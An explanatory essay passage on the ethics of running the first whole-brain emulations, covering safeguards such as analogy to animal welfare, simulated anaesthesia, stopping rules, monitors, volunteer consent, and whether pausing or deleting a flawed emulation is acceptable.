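Testers can use a result without first choosing one view. If they think there is a 50% chance that emulations can feel at all, a positive result in the screening example would mean about a 23% chance of distress instead of 45%. More tests of the same kind could change the 45% but not the 50%, because an emulation that could not feel would still produce the same reports and brain markers.

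## What should be done before and during the first test runs?

In a test run, engineers run an unproven emulation to see whether it works. No test could show in advance that the emulation won't suffer, so its builders would have to decide whether to start it despite that uncertainty. Several safeguards could make a bad run less likely or cut it short, but each would miss some faults.

### Treating a copy like the original

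Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposed a principle of analogy for emulated animals. Because nobody can check whether software feels anything, researchers should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the animal it copies, and treat it accordingly. For example, if it is cruel to pinch a mouse's tail, it is also cruel to pinch an emulated mouse's tail.

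He would drop the assumption given good evidence against it. In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, he gave the example of electrical activity unlike the real animal's. He thought something like an epileptic seizure might also suggest a lack of consciousness, though that case worried him more. The worry seems justified, since people stay aware during some seizures and may feel terror.

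The principle gives an emulation only as much protection as the original has. Chomanski (2022) notes in *Sims and Vulnerability* that the US Animal Welfare Act leaves out rats and mice, the animals researchers use most. Rules attached to federal health funding do cover them, but a private company's emulated mouse might have no legal protection even if courts treated it like a biological mouse.

Sandberg also suggests virtual painkillers. According to Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, researchers could give these to emulated animals or leave out the pain systems altogether. Engineers can delete a signal more cleanly than a drug can block it, but they have to know which signals to delete. Removing pain signals from a simulated body would not prevent pain that starts within the brain, and removing all pain would still leave fear, hunger and breathlessness. It would also make the emulation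 less like the original and weaken comparisons between them. Painkillers therefore suit experiments on vision or movement better than a test of the complete emulation.

### Small animals first, then parts of a brain

Sandberg expects researchers to emulate snails and fruit flies before mice, according to Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one*. Starting with these smaller animals would expose crude faults, such as runaway loops, in brains that probably have less capacity to suffer. Researchers could also compare the emulations with many living animals.

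But success with flies would reveal little about delusions or disconnection in people, because a fly can't report hearing voices and its brain has no 100 mm axons for tracing software to cut. Emulating small animals also wouldn't avoid harming real ones. In a talk described in io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, Sandberg pointed out that simulations can't replace laboratory animals until they are accurate, and making them accurate will probably require experiments on those animals.

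With a larger brain, engineers could run one region at a time and compare its activity with recordings before connecting it to the others. This would help them locate a fault, but they would miss faults that depend on several regions.

Isolating a brain region can also create faults, such as false memories, or seizures once the region is connected. Engineers could reduce both risks by feeding the region recorded input and keeping its synapses fixed.

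An isolated region might also feel something. Recordings from surgically disconnected hemispheres suggest this is unlikely but can't rule it out. The cerebellum seems a safer place to start than a large piece of cortex, because people born without a cerebellum are still conscious.

### Starting the emulation asleep

Builders could start a whole emulation in a state modelled on deep sleep or anaesthesia. They might set acetylcholine low, so that the cortex produces slow waves, or strengthen inhibition through GABA receptors, as many anaesthetics do. They would look for runaway activity and check that a pulse of stimulation caused only a simple response. They could then raise arousal in small steps, repeating the checks at each step.

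Running the first tests under simulated anaesthesia or sleep could catch the grossest faults while the emulation was probably unaware. However, a construction error might stop the simulated anaesthetic from working. If the GABA receptors were modelled incorrectly, a setting that would have made the original person unconscious might leave the emulation awake. Even in healthy brains, real anaesthetics sometimes fail to prevent awareness, and sleepers can have nightmares.

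Many faults, such as memory loss or a belief that one's wife is an impostor, would appear only after the emulation wakes. Waking could itself be distressing, since some patients, especially young children, come out of anaesthesia confused and agitated.

### Short runs with limits fixed in advance

By analogy with drug trials, engineers should start one copy of an emulation and examine the results before starting more. In 2006, researchers in London gave six healthy volunteers a new antibody, TGN1412, about ten minutes apart. All six developed organ failure within a day, though they survived. Regulators now advise researchers to give a new drug to one person and wait before treating the next.

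Engineers should set the time limit in simulated time, since an emulation may run much faster than a living brain. A fixed limit works even if nobody recognises the emulation's distress.

Short runs would miss faults that develop slowly, such as drifting synaptic weights or false beliefs. Harm was similarly delayed in a 2016 drug trial in Rennes, France. Dozens of volunteers had taken low doses of BIA 10-2474 without serious trouble before one group began taking a higher dose every day. On the fifth day, a man in that group went to hospital, and staff gave the others their next dose the following morning. The man died, and several of the others became ill. A stopping rule therefore has to halt every copy as soon as one shows a serious problem.

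Builders would probably lengthen the runs after enough short ones had gone well. If *n* independent runs show no distress, and the test detects a share *s* of distressed runs, the highest rate of distress still consistent with the results (at 95% confidence) is roughly

$$\frac{3}{n\,s}$$

Even if a test detected every case of distress, 30 clean runs would leave open the possibility that 10% of runs involve distress. If the test detected only 38% of cases, that possible rate would rise to about 26%, and getting it below 3% would take around 300 clean runs.

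More runs also mean more chances to cause harm. Checking whether coarse arithmetic slightly raises the risk of a bad outcome could take more than 400 runs per setting. If each run lasted a simulated hour and a tenth of the runs involved distress throughout, 400 runs would cause 40 simulated hours of distress. That is a good reason to test the arithmetic on small circuits where possible.

### Automatic halts and independent monitors

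An automatic alarm could stop the run when activity began to resemble a seizure. If the alarm checked once per simulated second and went off by mistake once in 1,000 checks, a run of one simulated hour would have a 97% chance of at least one false alarm. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a false alarm rate of about one in 70,000 checks.

When the alarm goes off, engineers should save the emulation's state, pause it and inspect it, rather than make the alarm less sensitive. A false alarm would then only delay the test. Engineers should also set alarms for particular regions, to catch seizures too small to affect total firing. None of these alarms would reliably detect terror that occurs without a seizure, as it does in some patients with catatonia.

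Large drug trials often have a monitoring committee that sees the results before the researchers do and can recommend stopping the trial. An emulation project could go further and let outsiders halt a run themselves. These outsiders should include someone whose only job is to represent the emulation. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, quoted by io9, warned that the first conscious machines would have no representative on any ethics committee.

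Chomanski doubts that such bodies would protect emulations well. He cites harsh criticism of existing research review boards and studies that found no workable way to measure how well the boards perform. He also expects interest groups to influence who gets a licence to create emulations, especially if there is money or prestige in it. These are reasons to publish the monitors' decisions and choose monitors with no stake in the project. Leaving the decision to the builders would be no safer, because they have the most to gain from continuing. Even honest monitors could act only on distress that their instruments detected.

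### Consent before scanning

The person whose brain will be scanned could agree to the risks beforehand. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, recommend accepting only volunteers aged 21 to 65 and excluding the project's staff and their families, who might feel pressure to take part. They also suggest a long training period, like an astronaut's, so that people with doubts can withdraw in time.

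Besides consenting to the scan, the volunteer should specify in the consent form how many copies engineers may run, what should make them stop, whether they may edit or delete a flawed copy, and who decides if the copy can't. Sandberg notes that the scan would probably destroy the brain, so he thinks scanning a living person would be equivalent to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success.

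No volunteer could be fully informed, because nobody knows what a faulty emulation would experience. It is also unclear whether the volunteer's consent would count as the emulation's. If the emulation is the same person as the volunteer, people could, as Chomanski suggests, hire an organisation before the scan to protect them afterwards. If the emulation is someone new, the volunteer's consent is more like a parent's decision on behalf of a child.

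Ronald Dworkin argued that doctors should follow the wishes dementia patients expressed while they were competent. Rebecca Dresser objected that this could harm a patient who now seems content. An emulation could raise the same conflict if the volunteer had asked engineers to delete any copy that couldn't recognise his children, and such a copy begged to continue. The volunteer's earlier consent seems a good enough reason to pause the copy, but a much weaker reason to delete it against its will.

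The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for medical research, has rules for research on people who can't consent. Researchers need permission from a legal representative and must respect a participant's refusal if the participant can express one. If the research is unlikely to help the participants themselves, researchers may do it only if it involves minimal risk and burden and can't be done with people who can consent.

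An early test run would mainly help later versions, and its risk would be more than minimal. Whether these rules would allow a human test run therefore depends largely on whether the volunteer's consent carries over to the emulation. Participants who can consent may also leave a study at any time. Feygin and colleagues worry about a volunteer who regrets the upload but can't have the emulation turned off because ethical rules forbid it.

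### Is halting a bad run a mercy, a killing or a pause?

The answer depends on what happens to the saved state:

| What engineers do | What the emulation loses |
|---|---|
| Pause it and later resume from the same moment | nothing except time in the outside world |
| Return it to an earlier saved state | memories of everything since then |
| Store it with no plan to resume | all future experience, unless somebody restarts it |
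| Delete every saved state | all future experience, permanently |

Pausing the emulation is the easiest response to justify because it stops any suffering at once and engineers can reverse it. But an emulation that was terrified when they paused it would still be terrified when they resumed it, so they should try to correct the fault before resuming.

Sandberg calls returning an emulation to an earlier state a partial death. He thinks it may not be as bad as an ordinary death, because the emulation continues and loses only its most recent memories. That seems right if it loses a minute, but less so if it loses ten years.

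Permanent storage and deletion are closer to killing. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes Sandberg's view that if it is unethical to end life support for a human in the same condition, it is also unethical to end the emulation. He recognized that this could leave many emulated "patients" who needed significant resources and had no realistic chance of a cure. In many countries, however, doctors may withdraw a human patient's life support if the patient refuses it or it no longer serves the patient's interests.

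Evidence that an emulation is conscious might be a reason to stop it. In *Brain damage and the moral significance of consciousness*, Kahane and Savulescu question the common assumption that signs of consciousness in a brain-damaged patient always give strong reason to keep the patient alive. Being aware in such a condition might be worse than being unaware. Unlike these patients, an emulation can be paused, which ends its experience as a mercy killing would but preserves any chance of repair.

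An emulation that is suffering might also ask its operator to end the simulation and destroy the backups, a case that Linssen and Koene imagine and compare to euthanasia. If a fault had caused the wish to die, engineers could pause the emulation, correct the fault and ask again. An emulation that still wanted to die after the repair would have a much stronger claim to have its request granted.

An emulation's request to keep running is harder to handle than a request to stop. The io9 article proposes that conscious emulations should have a right not to be shut down against their will. If that right covered pauses, engineers couldn't pause an emulation to repair it if it wrongly insisted it was well, as people with anosognosia do. A right not to be deleted or stored indefinitely would avoid this problem.

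### May builders discard flawed versions?

Builders would probably make many versions from one scan and keep the best. Koene (2025), in *From Structure to Self*, lists discarding imperfect emulations among the ethical problems of developing a working one. He notes that such problems depend on assumptions about the philosophy of mind.

An emulation that has never run has had no experiences, so deleting it seems no worse than deleting any other file. Once it has run, whether it is acceptable to replace a flawed version with a better one depends partly on whether the two are the same person. If they are, the replacement is like a treatment that causes some amnesia, but if they are separate people, the flawed one dies and someone else benefits.

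Koene draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, such as links of memory and character. On this view, replacing an emulation with another from the same scan would lose very little after ten seconds of running but far more after a year, which is another reason to look for faults early.

Builders could avoid the choice by repairing the running version instead of starting again. The emulation would keep its memories, but also any false beliefs and trauma that the fault had caused. An emulation that understood the options could choose for itself. For one that didn't, the volunteer's earlier instructions would be the best available guide, and builders could store the flawed version in case it could be repaired later. Storing an emulation should cost much less than running it, but storage would offer little protection unless someone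 funds it and remains responsible for the emulation if the company fails.

### Should anyone start at all?

Metzinger thinks the risk is serious enough to justify a ban. He has compared building the first conscious machines to engineering human infants with cognitive and emotional deficits for the sake of research. *Two Principles for Robot Ethics* (Metzinger, 2013) proposes a principle of negative synthetic phenomenology, roughly that nobody should create artificial suffering or risk doing so. In 2021 he called for a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. One of his main concerns is that people could copy a suffering system many times before anyone understood what they had done.

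Chomanski objects that outlawing emulations would give up any benefits and could create a black market run by unscrupulous people. A ban on human test runs until 2050 might delay little, because human emulation is probably decades away, but a ban that included mice could delay medical research and the replacement of laboratory animals. In 2021 Larry Carbone estimated that US laboratories used about 111 million rats and mice a year, though other researchers dispute the figure. If emulations could replace even a small share of these animals, a ban that included mice might cause more suffering than it prevented.

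In 2024 the philosopher Jonathan Birch argued that society should take precautions in proportion to the risk once there is a realistic possibility that a system can feel, without waiting for proof. Panels of ordinary citizens, informed by experts, would decide whether a precaution was acceptable in principle, adequate, no more burdensome than necessary and consistent with their other commitments. Birch thinks insects meet the standard of realistic possibility. If an emulated fly met it too, a panel might allow researchers to test its feeding circuits but not to punish it thousands of times without a good reason. However, nobody can say how likely an emulation is to suffer, so two reasonable panels could reach very different decisions.

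Chomanski focuses more on who has power over the emulation. He imagines a genie who offers to let a frozen embryo become a child, but would also give one man a hidden device that can alter the child's mind or kill the child at any time. Accepting would be fine if everyone were perfectly just and wrong if everyone were cruel, but real people are in between, so he wants institutions that make it profitable to treat emulations well. Emulations could earn money and pay competing companies to protect them, or choose which country to belong to.

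This might work for a healthy emulation with a job. An emulation in its first test run would have no income, and if it were mute or deluded it couldn't choose a protector. His proposal for emulated animals fits this case better. Outsiders could sue on behalf of a mistreated emulation and keep part of the damages. This would give them a reason to look for abuse, but they would need access to the project's records to find it.

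Linssen and Koene suggest legal minimum standards for fidelity, because cheap emulations might make people prone to mental disorders, including new ones. They also want clear rules on liability. An operator could be responsible if the upload caused defects or if years of running at low fidelity damaged the emulation.

A minimum standard would protect later customers better than the first test subjects, because builders can check the wiring map and the arithmetic in advance but have to run the emulation to measure most aspects of its fidelity. Liability could apply from the start, but it would give a company a reason to delete evidence of harm. The law would therefore have to require builders to keep logs and saved states, and to protect them, since they would contain a person's private memories.

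Some critics think these precautions might protect emulations that feel nothing, and that every halt would then waste time. Sandberg answers that it is better to be safe than sorry, but he doesn't want to stop the research. He told Live Science that people can't settle whether software can suffer by reasoning alone, and will have to build these systems and ask them.

This objection matters more when the precaution is more burdensome. Saving the state and pausing after an alarm would waste little even if emulations felt nothing. A long ban on emulated mice could hold back research considerably, so it needs a stronger case that they can suffer. Going ahead with the first human test run also needs a strong case, because it could harm a person who might never have agreed to take part.
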